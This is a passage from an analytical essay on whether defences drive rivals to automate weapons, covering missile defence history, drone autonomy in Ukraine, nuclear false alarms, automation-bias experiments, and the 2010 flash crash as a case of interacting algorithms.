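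This last objection is his best, and it also applies to automation. A navy that expects its rival to match every step may decide that automating isn't worth the trouble. The theory that automation *necessarily* provokes automation leaves out this possibility.

Wohlstetter's numbers are less damaging to McNamara than they seem, because all 51 forecasts concerned missiles and bombers, not defences. American officials did overestimate Soviet defences, the kind of mistake Wohlstetter said they didn't make. McNamara told Johnson in his memorandum that the United States must plan for the Soviets to have some sort of ABM system around their major cities by the early 1970s. By then the Soviets had one only around Moscow, and the Tallinn system had turned out to be poor at stopping missiles, so the large defence that MIRVs were supposed to beat mostly didn't exist.

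His dates also matter because he stopped counting warheads in 1972, only two years after the first MIRVs entered service. By the end of the Cold War, each superpower had more than 10,000 deployed warheads. Part of the fall in American spending came from scrapping air defences, which shrank from over 8,000 interceptor aircraft and missiles in 1959 to less than a seventh of that in 1972. If the Americans scrapped these defences because Soviet missiles had made them less useful, they were reacting to the Soviets in a way that saved money.

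The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think-tank, argued that the United States had never been the lead cause of an action-reaction arms race. It found examples where the United States acted and the Soviet Union did not, and examples of the reverse. Those examples count against McNamara's claim that actions "necessarily" trigger reactions. But the institute accepted that the two countries' programmes had interacted, which fits his milder statement in the same speech that each influenced the other's plans.

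### More weapons or more automation?

MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads, are weak evidence about a race in reaction speed because adopting them did not give machines the decision to fire. A missile with three warheads needs the same presidential order as a missile with one. Computers steer the warheads after launch, but they also guided earlier missiles that carried only one.

The defenders did automate more. Nike-Zeus, the American design of the 1950s, had an interceptor so slow that it had to launch while the incoming warhead was still in space. Light decoys travel just like heavy warheads there, so the crew could not tell which to shoot. The system's radars turned mechanically and could follow only a few objects at once, so a large attack would have overwhelmed them.

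Nike-X was designed to fix both problems. Its Sprint missile accelerated so fast that the defenders could wait until the incoming objects were deep in the atmosphere, where air resistance separates the decoys from the warheads. Its radars stayed still and steered their beams electronically, which McNamara said was a million times faster than turning a radar. But waiting left only about 10 seconds to respond. A battery could defend a zone about 20 miles high, and a warhead descending at an angle of 30 degrees would travel 40 miles through it at four miles a second. No officer could sort warheads from decoys and assign an interceptor to each in that time, especially with dozens arriving together.

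In this case, decoys and large attacks pushed the defence towards automation, much as faster anti-ship missiles did with Aegis. For the theory to hold, an automated defence must also lead the attacker to automate its own decisions, and there is little sign of that in the American record. American planners answered Soviet defences with decoys, new missiles and more warheads, and McNamara expected the Soviets to answer an American defence by enlarging their missile force.

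More weapons can still leave leaders with less time to decide. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, neither can destroy the other's force, because that would take 2,000 missiles. With three warheads per missile, the side that shoots first needs only 667 missiles and has 333 left over. Both governments then have a reason to launch before the enemy's warheads land. Their presidents have minutes to make a decision that could previously have waited, even though neither country has automated anything.

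### From the end of the treaty to Golden Dome

The 1972 ABM Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union kept both countries' missile defences very small until the United States withdrew in June 2002. The US government said the country needed protection from small attacks by countries such as North Korea. The 2001 article *National Missile Defense* had warned that Russia and China might not believe this and might react in ways that left the United States less safe.

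The defence that followed was modest. By the end of 2017 it had 44 interceptors, each designed to fly into space and hit a warhead at high speed, while Russia had well over 1,000 strategic warheads. In *Defending the United States*, Fetter and Sankaran (2022) judged the system limited and unproven more than 20 years after engineers first developed it. The Pentagon had still not shown that the system could cope with simple, cheap countermeasures.

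Russia nevertheless presented its new weapons as an answer to American missile defence. On 1 March 2018 President Vladimir Putin showed parliament a series of nuclear systems and linked them to the American withdrawal from the treaty. Avangard is a warhead that glides and manoeuvres in the upper atmosphere instead of following a predictable arc through space. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a very long range, meant to fly around defences. Poseidon, the uncrewed underwater vehicle, is meant to travel beneath them. In October 2025 Russia said it had tested both Burevestnik and Poseidon.

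The timing only partly supports Putin. Soviet engineers were working on gliding warheads in the 1980s, long before the treaty ended. But President Ronald Reagan had announced an ambitious missile defence plan in 1983, so the early work may have been a reaction to that plan. Russia may also have worried less about the 44 interceptors than about what the United States could build next, which is what McNamara meant by "realistically potential actions".

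That worry became more reasonable in January 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered a much larger defence, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from both "peer" and smaller rivals. It would include interceptors based in space. In May he put the cost at $175 billion. Russia and China had called the project deeply destabilising in a joint statement earlier that month, and China's foreign ministry warned of an arms race in space.

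The space-based interceptors would depend heavily on automation. They are supposed to hit a missile while its engines are still burning, which for a long-range missile lasts roughly three to five minutes. Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds, satellites need 45 seconds to detect and track the missile, and the interceptor needs 110 seconds to reach it. That leaves 25 seconds for someone to decide whether it is an attack, a test or a satellite launch. If the nearest interceptor needs 25 seconds longer to arrive, no time is left to decide. Although the system would be defensive, a mistake could destroy another country's space rocket.

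So far Russia has responded to missile defence mostly with new weapons. Burevestnik and Poseidon would have to steer themselves for many hours, possibly without contact, so they would rely more on automation after launch than an ordinary missile does. Nothing Russia has announced about them takes the launch decision away from people.

China's response may affect decision time more directly. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 operational warheads by mid-2024, up from the low 200s in 2020, and reported that it was moving towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack. A country that can fire before it is hit has more missiles to send against a defence. But launching on warning would also help against accurate American weapons aimed at Chinese silos, and Beijing says little about its reasons. A person would still make the decision to launch, but with less time to think.

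### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine the connection between defence and automation is much more direct. At the start of the war, pilots steered most small attack drones by radio, watching video from the drone's camera. Jammers drown out the radio signal, and a jammer left switched on can block every drone on its frequencies without anyone deciding about each one. In *Meatgrinder*, published in May 2023, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think-tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, in large part because of Russian jamming.

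Jamming does most harm at the end of a flight, when the drone drops low near a defended target. Engineers on both sides therefore gave drones software that can finish the attack alone. The pilot locks on to a target on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it even if the radio link fails. Ukrainian units were using such drones in 2024. A March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think-tank, reported that automated guidance could raise the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need fewer than two drones for each hit instead of nearly seven. Such figures come largely from people who build and use the drones, and probably reflect good conditions more than average ones.

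The pilot still chooses the target but may be unable to change that decision later. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover its last 500 metres. If jamming cuts the link at the start of that stretch and a civilian then steps into view, nobody can call the drone off.

Ukraine has also automated some of its air defences. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with large numbers of long-range drones, including more than 800 drones and decoys in one night in September 2025. That year Ukraine presented Sky Sentinel, a gun turret that finds, tracks and aims at incoming drones with little human help. It also began building cheap interceptor drones in large numbers. A pilot steers most of these towards the target, and some can home in by themselves at the end.

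| System | What the machine does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled attack drone | Keeps itself steady in flight | The target, the route and the final dive |
| Attack drone with final guidance | Follows a chosen target to impact | The target, and whether to abort while the link holds |
| Automated gun turret | Finds, tracks and aims | When to switch it on and, depending on its settings, whether to fire |
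| Interceptor drone | Homes in at the end, in some models | When to launch it and what to attack |
| Russian V2U attack drone, as Ukraine describes it | Searches for and selects a target | Where and when to launch it |

The V2U in the last row would be the biggest change, because its software chooses what to hit. Ukrainian military intelligence described it in June 2025 after examining recovered drones. The agency could inspect the hardware, but it had an interest in making Russia look reckless. Finding a computer that can select targets also doesn't show how often Russian units let it do so.

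This is the best evidence so far that a defence can lead an attacker to automate. But attackers automated the final approach because jamming cut the pilot's radio link, whereas in the theory they automate because people react too slowly. With a working link, most pilots would have had plenty of time to steer.

Another way to keep the link between pilot and drone is a thin fibre-optic cable that trails behind the drone. Russian units began using drones with these cables in 2024, and Ukrainian units soon did too. Radio jamming can't affect a signal inside a cable, so the pilot keeps full control until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, which is why it hasn't replaced automated guidance. But soldiers facing severe jamming still used these drones widely, which left the decision with a human.

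Time matters more for the turret. A long-range drone flying at 50 metres a second straight over a gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres is within reach for about a minute, which is long enough for one gunner to deal with it. If 10 drones arrive together, the gunner has six seconds for each. Ukraine could in principle use more gunners, but it is short of people, and a machine that can run day and night would be attractive whether or not Russia had automated anything.

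### Telling a reaction from a parallel choice

Two rivals may automate at about the same time because each is reacting to the other, or because both can suddenly buy the same cheap computer. In Richardson's equations, the first cause is the reaction term and the second is the constant push. Four kinds of evidence can help tell them apart, though each can mislead.

Timing is the simplest test. MIRV research that began before Americans knew about the Moscow defence could not have been a response to that particular system. But weapons take years to build, and a careful government prepares for what its rival may have by then. Garwin said that McNamara wanted MIRVs because the Soviets might one day build an ABM system, in which case the response came before the defence it was meant to counter. Timing is more useful in Ukraine, where engineers can change a drone in weeks. If units facing heavy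 jamming adopted automated guidance well before units of the same army facing little, jamming would explain the difference much better than cheap chips, which both groups could buy.

Another test is whether the automation outlasts its original cause. If armies wanted automated guidance only to counter jamming, they should lose interest in it wherever fibre-optic cable solves that problem. If they keep it, as the Americans kept their MIRVs after 1972, they must have other reasons for wanting it by then.

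Officials' stated reasons for building weapons are easy to find, but they are unreliable because blaming a rival helps generals win funding and helps presidents look peaceful. Putin would probably have called his weapons a response to American policy even if Russian designers had wanted them for other reasons. Private documents are more reliable. McNamara's argument is more credible because he gave it to Johnson in secret before he gave it to the public, although he was also trying to win a dispute with his generals at the time.

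The fourth test is whether states without the same rival did the same thing. Britain faced the Moscow defences too, but had far fewer missiles than the United States. Its answer was an upgrade called Chevaline, which entered service in 1982. Chevaline relied on decoys and did not give each warhead its own target. That fits a force whose main problem was reaching Moscow. The Americans also wanted to hit many separate targets, and they chose a weapon that could both get through the defences and do that.

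South Asia offers a second comparison. Stimson Center's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, a collection of essays, describes India's interest in multiple warheads as partly a response to China and partly the result of its own weapons scientists' ambitions. Another essay predicted that Pakistan would follow, especially if India also built missile defences. Pakistan announced a test of a missile designed for multiple warheads in January 2017, seven years before India did, and said it was responding to missile defences in the region. Pakistan can't have been copying an Indian MIRV that India had not yet tested, so a reaction to Indian defences fits the order of events much better. However, Pakistan, like Russia, had good reason to describe its new weapon as a response.

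The same test gives the action-reaction claim less support when applied to automation. By 2016, hobbyists' camera drones could follow a moving person, years before jamming in Ukraine gave armies an urgent reason to put similar software on weapons. Israel's Harpy drone is older still, and it was built to attack radars whether or not their crews had automated anything. In the 2000s, a South Korean company developed a sentry gun for the border with North Korea that could detect and track intruders by itself. North Korea had no comparable machine, but South Korea had a long border to watch and a shrinking supply of young conscripts.

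Comparisons with other countries will get harder because armies everywhere have watched the war in Ukraine and are buying what seemed to work there. A country that automates in 2026 with no automated rival may simply be copying. Researchers would learn more from records of the settings that armies use. If an army let its turrets fire without human approval soon after learning that its enemy had done so, while similar armies facing slower enemies kept the approval step, that would be good evidence of counter-automation. But armies rarely publish those settings, and an enemy who captures a turret may be unable to tell which setting was in use.

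## Can people supervise when they have minutes or seconds?

Someone with four seconds to decide and only the machine's recommendation to rely on can do little more than approve it. People have minutes in nuclear warning but may have only seconds in air defence. In both, people have caught a machine's mistake during actual alarms. In air defence, people have also made fatal mistakes or failed to stop them.

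### The president's share of 30 minutes

The president has less than half of a land-based missile's 30-minute flight to decide how to respond. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the US Senate (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines shortly after launch and ground radars later track the missiles themselves. Because the two kinds of sensor rely on different physical effects, something that fools one is unlikely to fool the other.

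In a timeline for launch on warning published by Global Zero (2020), which campaigns against nuclear weapons, radars detect land-based missiles 10 to 15 minutes after launch, and the president is involved from about minute 10 to minute 17. Robert Gates, a White House official in the late 1970s who later ran the CIA, put the time for a decision at three to seven minutes (quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012).

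| | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to impact | About 30 minutes | About 15 minutes, or less from close to the coast |
| Satellites detect it | Shortly after launch | Shortly after launch |
| Radar confirms it | 10–15 minutes after launch | Within minutes of launch |
| Left for the president | 3–7 minutes | Less, and possibly nothing before impact |

A president who decides at minute 17 leaves 13 minutes for the order to reach the crews and for the missiles to launch. One with missiles safe on submarines could wait longer, but Hart and Goldwater warned that an attack by submarine missiles could quickly destroy many of the radars and command posts, so a president who waited might know less as time went on.

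Early one morning, the Pentagon phoned William Odom, military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report a submarine missile launched off Oregon. It was a false alarm, but according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, Odom told Brzezinski that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". This was probably the alarm that Hart and Goldwater date to 3 October 1979, when a radar mistook an old rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile.

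### November 1979: a test that looked like an attack

In 1979, American officers held 78 conferences to assess signs of a threat to North America, about one every five days, and they held another 69 in the first half of 1980. Over those 18 months they held the next level of conference, which brings in senior commanders, only four times. They had never held the conference that brings in the president.

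One of the four came on 9 November 1979, when screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command responsible for missile warning, showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the pattern matched an all-out strike on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The same attack appeared at other command posts, so a local fault seemed unlikely.

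The military began to react before anyone knew whether the attack was real. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board.

However, the satellites and radars showed no missiles. An official account published by the National Security Archive says that staff could not immediately tell that the display was false, but found enough anomalies to dismiss it in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack. By either count, a president's time to decide could have run out while officers were still checking.

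Simulated attack data, meant for a test, had got into the live warning system, and people caught the mistake. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. But after four months of work, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, which might have been human error, computer error or both.

### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

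At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Strategic Air Command still ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed incoming land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles too.

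Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts decided within minutes that the warning was false. The posts decided this because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The incident lasted about 30 minutes, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo to Carter.

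Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens were correct, and its staff could not see what they were sending to the other posts.

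Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error came back, and bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers had by then installed software to recognise the error, but it was slow to do so, and people again had to identify the false alarm. The congressional auditor, GAO (1985), later blamed lax test procedures as well as the chip.

### September 1983: a sensor that was wrong

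The American false alarm of June 1980 came from faulty messages, while the sensors worked correctly. Stanislav Petrov had a harder problem, because his false warning came from the satellites themselves. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in his bunker near Moscow showed one American missile on its way, and later four more.

Petrov couldn't immediately check the satellite warning against ground radar, because Soviet radars could not detect missiles beyond the horizon. But he believed that a real American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was new. After several minutes the radars still showed nothing. He treated the warning as a malfunction, and no missiles arrived. Investigators later found that sunlight on high clouds had lined up with the satellites' orbits and looked like launches. Engineers then added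 a cross-check with a satellite in a different orbit.

Petrov's main reason would not have helped in November 1979, when the screens showed an attack of about the size planners expected. It could also have failed if the United States had opened a war with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders, the danger Perimeter was meant to deal with. Petrov was right, but he relied partly on a guess about American strategy.

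### How close did they come?

Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. Starting a bomber's engines is easy to reverse, and sending it to attack would have required several more decisions by senior leaders. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that there would be other false alerts but that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. Brown also told Carter that he considered the situation very serious.

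The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that commanders might have launched bombers, or done something worse, if the alarms had come during a crisis or at the same time as a Soviet missile test. Bruce Blair, the American expert on nuclear command, thought the safeguards were weakening because American war plans in the late 1970s had added an option to launch while an attack was still under way. The Soviet Union might also have reacted to the American alert. When journalists asked about this, a US official could only say he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

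In Gates's account, the most alarming one, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

The date of this call is uncertain. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places it in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because that incident began at 2.26 a.m. Its fault, which turned zeros into twos, could also have produced the figure of 2,200, but not 250. Gates was also retelling what Brzezinski had told him. If the story is accurate, Carter might have had a few minutes to decide while his closest security adviser urged retaliation, and nobody can know what he would have done.

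It is equally hard to say how close the 1983 alarm came to causing a launch. Petrov could not fire anything himself, and accounts differ on whether he told his superiors about the alarm before it was over. If he had reported it as real, the decision would have gone to leaders who deeply distrusted the United States, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. But those leaders might also have doubted the alarm because it showed only five missiles, far fewer than they would have expected in an American first strike.

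### When people make the mistake

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system was reportedly in a semi-automatic mode, with a person in the loop, and the captain authorised the shot. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Researchers call this *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting a machine's output despite good reason to rely on it.

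That description may overstate how well the machine performed. Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. But the crew had also misread a transponder signal and labelled the aircraft as an Iranian F-14, and the system then displayed their mistaken label. The crew fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, and a president is unlikely to have longer than that to respond to a warning of attack.

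Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 made the opposite mistake when they shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) blame both human and machine failures, including errors in automated tracking and in the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft. The computer classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew accepted that classification.

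It is less clear whether the Patriot operators were in the loop or on the loop. Horowitz's 2019 paper describes them as in the loop, but Horowitz and Kahn say that army practice defaulted to the automated settings, which is closer to being on the loop. The operators who hit the F/A-18 had reportedly made their launchers ready without meaning to fire, while the system was still in automatic mode.

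British investigators found that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. They thought if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew facing a real missile might have died by waiting. Telling crews to trust the machine less would not solve the problem either, since the Vincennes crew would have done better to trust its radar data more.

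### Testing automation bias

The Patriot crews seem to have shown *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Horowitz and Kahn tested for it with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether the aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they judged ten pictures with part of the aircraft hidden, and had 10 or 7 seconds for each.

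In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either well tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could change their first answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. These figures measure how much people relied on the AI, and changing an answer was often the right thing to do.

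Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the comparison group.

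Those rates are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when it was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while for the public this made almost no difference.

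The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably overstates how common aversion is compared with bias. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 519 trials. The paper counts 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include cases in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, and keeping that answer isn't aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

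The results suggest that training may help, but they don't prove it, because the cadets differed from the public in other ways. They had chosen to enter a military academy, knew more about AI before the experiment, and took part three years later. The cadets were also not under fire, and the experiment couldn't test whether people miss a threat because the machine raises no alarm.

Making machines more accurate may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a system get 10,000 signals right has had little practice at doubting it.

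### What the record leaves out

People caught the false alarms of November 1979, 3 June 1980, 6 June 1980 and September 1983, but this is weaker evidence of human reliability than it sounds. Officers who missed one serious false alarm in five would still have a 41 per cent chance of catching all four. The two June alarms also had the same cause and came three days apart, so they hardly count as separate tests.

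The cases are also a selected sample. If a false alarm had led to a full nuclear war, there might be no historians to add it to the list, so the lack of such a case doesn't show that one was unlikely. Some failures would still leave a record, because a leader could stop an alarm that officers had wrongly passed on. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket reportedly set off a Russian alarm that reached President Boris Yeltsin, who did not launch.

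Air-defence accidents have the opposite bias, because governments investigate when a ship shoots down an airliner, but nobody counts the hundreds of airliners that crews correctly leave alone. The Vincennes and Patriot cases show that trained people can fail in these ways, but not how often they do.

The value of human supervision also depends on what would have replaced it. A machine programmed to launch whenever NORAD's message reported missiles could have started a war in June 1980, but not if it also required a satellite and a radar to detect them. Part of the officers' work was therefore a simple comparison that software can also do, and NORAD later automated some of it. People were more useful when nobody had planned for the fault, as on 6 June, when the software written to recognise the error missed it at first.

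### Time, independent information and authority to refuse

People do better when they have time to check, something independent to check against, and permission to say no.

| Case | Time | Independent information | Freedom to refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | 6–8 minutes | Satellites and radars | Officers could wait while forces went on alert | Caught |
| June 1980 | Minutes | Direct sensor data and other command posts | The same | Caught |
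| September 1983 | Minutes | Little at first, then radar | Petrov used his own judgement | Caught |
| Vincennes, 1988 | About 7 minutes | Correct radar data, which the crew misread | The captain could hold fire, but feared for his ship | 290 killed |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Seconds | Little | The army had trained the crew to trust the system | 2 killed |

Five cases can't prove a rule, and the Vincennes case shows that all three conditions may not be enough when people are under fire. But each condition is useless without the others. On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command officers phoned NORAD because they doubted their own screen. An officer with seven seconds could not have made that call, however good NORAD's information was.

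An order can also take away a person's freedom to refuse. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had orders to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Afterwards, he was usually supposed to check NORAD's warning against the direct sensor data first. The change gave him a reason to pause, though it would briefly delay the response to a real attack. Petrov's superiors did less to encourage such caution. He said they praised him at first, then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log, and he never received a promised reward.

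AI could strengthen or weaken the remaining condition, independent information. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could compare a suspected launch with known missiles, spot faulty sensors and combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than analysts can. That could save minutes, but if officers see only the combined assessment, they can't make the comparison that exposed the false alarm in June 1980. They would still need the separate sensor feeds and enough time to look at them.

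Nobody can supervise a ship's automated defences when a missile is seconds away, and an officer who can still veto in the last three seconds is mostly there to take the blame. The crew has to decide beforehand when to use the automatic mode and which areas and targets to allow.

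## What happens when automated systems respond to each other

When two ships in automatic mode meet, each machine's next move depends on the other's last one. Both machines can work as designed and still produce a result that neither captain wanted. Militaries have published very little about such encounters, but financial exchanges record every trade, so the best evidence comes from the "flash crash" in American markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010.

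### The crash of 6 May 2010

Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, spent almost five months investigating the crash. Their *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* traces the crash to the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000.

At 2.32 p.m., with markets already falling because of the European debt crisis, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had made a sale at least this large once in the previous year, using a mixture of manual orders and algorithms that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, whereas the new algorithm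 sold all 75,000 in 20 minutes.

Many of the early buyers were high-frequency trading firms, which use computers to trade rapidly and avoid holding large positions for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2.41 and 2.44, trading nearly 140,000 in all over those few minutes. The extra volume caused the fund's algorithm to sell faster.

Selling under a rule like this can trigger more selling. Suppose that each contract the algorithm sells leads other computers to trade it *k* more times within the minute. That adds 1 + *k* contracts to the volume, so the algorithm sells another 0.09 × (1 + *k*) in the next minute. If *k* is 5, that is about half a contract, and the effect dies away. If *k* is 12, it is 1.17 contracts, and sales grow by 17 per cent a minute. Sales start to grow when *k* exceeds about 10. As in Richardson's equations, the strength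 of the two reactions determines whether they settle down or escalate.

| Time (p.m.) | What the machines did | E-Mini price |
|---|---|---|
| 2.32 | The fund's algorithm started selling | Already well down on the day |
| 2.41–2.44 | High-frequency firms sold, and the algorithm sped up | Fell about 3% in four minutes |
| 2.45:13–2.45:27 | High-frequency firms traded 27,000 contracts, but bought only about 200 more than they sold | Fell another 1.7% |
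| 2.45:28 | The exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds | No trades |
| 2.45:33 onwards | Trading resumed, and the algorithm kept selling until about 2.51 | Stabilised, then recovered |

SEC official Berman (2010) said in the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that offers to buy the E-Mini had dropped from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to about 1,000 at the low point. But the offers closest to the current price, which traders could see, had stayed steady for most of the afternoon, so anyone watching them would have missed the warning and thought the market was healthy.

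The high-frequency traders' programs did not appear to malfunction either. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records of every account that traded the E-Mini that week and found that high-frequency firms responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. These firms and other short-term traders never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Testing any one of their programs on 5 May, the day before the crash, would probably have revealed no fault.

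It is less certain how much of the crash the fund caused. By 2.45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. Over the same 13 minutes, all long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more than long-term buyers bought, so the fund's sales alone were enough to account for the gap. But the fund sold its other 40,000 after that, mostly while prices were rising. The same algorithm did much less harm once buyers had returned. Berman thought the high-frequency firms had followed the price down with everyone else, neither directly causing the wave of selling nor steadying the market.

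American prosecutors later accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash, and in 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel. According to Markets Media, his orders averaged 504 contracts, compared with seven for other traders, and at times made up 40 per cent of the orders on one side of the market. Economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. This kind of deception is a bigger worry in war, because an enemy has every reason to feed false signals to machines that react automatically.

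### When the machines stopped

As the E-Mini began to recover, the prices of many individual shares collapsed. Many firms had programmed their trading systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that people could check what was happening. The staff who took over could not tell whether the prices were real or the result of a data error. Some left the market, while others traded by hand but could not keep up with almost ten times the usual volume.

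With so few real buyers left, some sell orders matched placeholder prices as low as one cent, which nobody had expected to use. Some buy orders went through at $100,000 a share. Procter & Gamble, one of the largest companies in America, was down 23 per cent at one point and 36 per cent a minute later. Berman was puzzled that investors across the whole market had not put up $25 million to buy it at the 23 per cent discount.

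Machines that kept trading did damage in the E-Mini, but the trouble in individual shares came when many machines stopped. Each firm's pause was sensible on its own, but the firms paused at different times and left the remaining traders with nobody to trade with. Berman compared this to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so many people can't see the field. A navy could have a similar problem if it programs its defences to hand control back to the crew when something looks odd, because the crew would take over at the hardest moment, with no practice at working at the machine's speed.

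### Circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* is a rule or device that temporarily halts automated action when set limits are passed. The one that stopped the E-Mini was designed to interrupt a chain reaction of sales. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and each of these sales can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the exchange's software halted trading when such a chain would have moved the E-Mini by more than 6 points, about half of one per cent. For five seconds, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The exchange then set a new price by auction, as it did every morning.

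The halt probably worked by letting buy orders build up, because five seconds is too short for most people to understand a market crash and respond to it. An advisory committee later said the halt had worked well but might be too short if important news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

The United States already had circuit breakers for the whole stock market. Kiplinger's *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work?* dates them to the aftermath of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost almost 23 per cent in a day. But according to an SEC notice, the lowest threshold in 2010 was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, and the flash crash stopped just short of that. Regulators changed the rules in 2013. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a US government guide for investors, gives the current thresholds as falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500. Reaching either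 of the first two before 3.25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and reaching the third stops it for the rest of the day. Individual shares have separate limits. Under the first version, introduced after the 2010 crash, exchanges paused trading in any covered share whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes.

Loops between machines do not always end in a crash. In 2019, data traffic in one American futures market grew tenfold in two months with no matching rise in trading. ForexLive (2019), citing the Wall Street Journal, says that two firms' algorithms had got into a loop as each tried to be the market's biggest player. The exchange responded by announcing penalties for firms that sent too many messages.

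In all of these cases, a third party could intervene without asking either side. Every E-Mini trade went through one exchange's computers, so the exchange could stop every trader at the same instant. Two navies have no shared system that a third party could shut down. Each could build limits into its own machines but couldn't switch off the other's, and it might be suspicious if the other side suddenly stopped firing.

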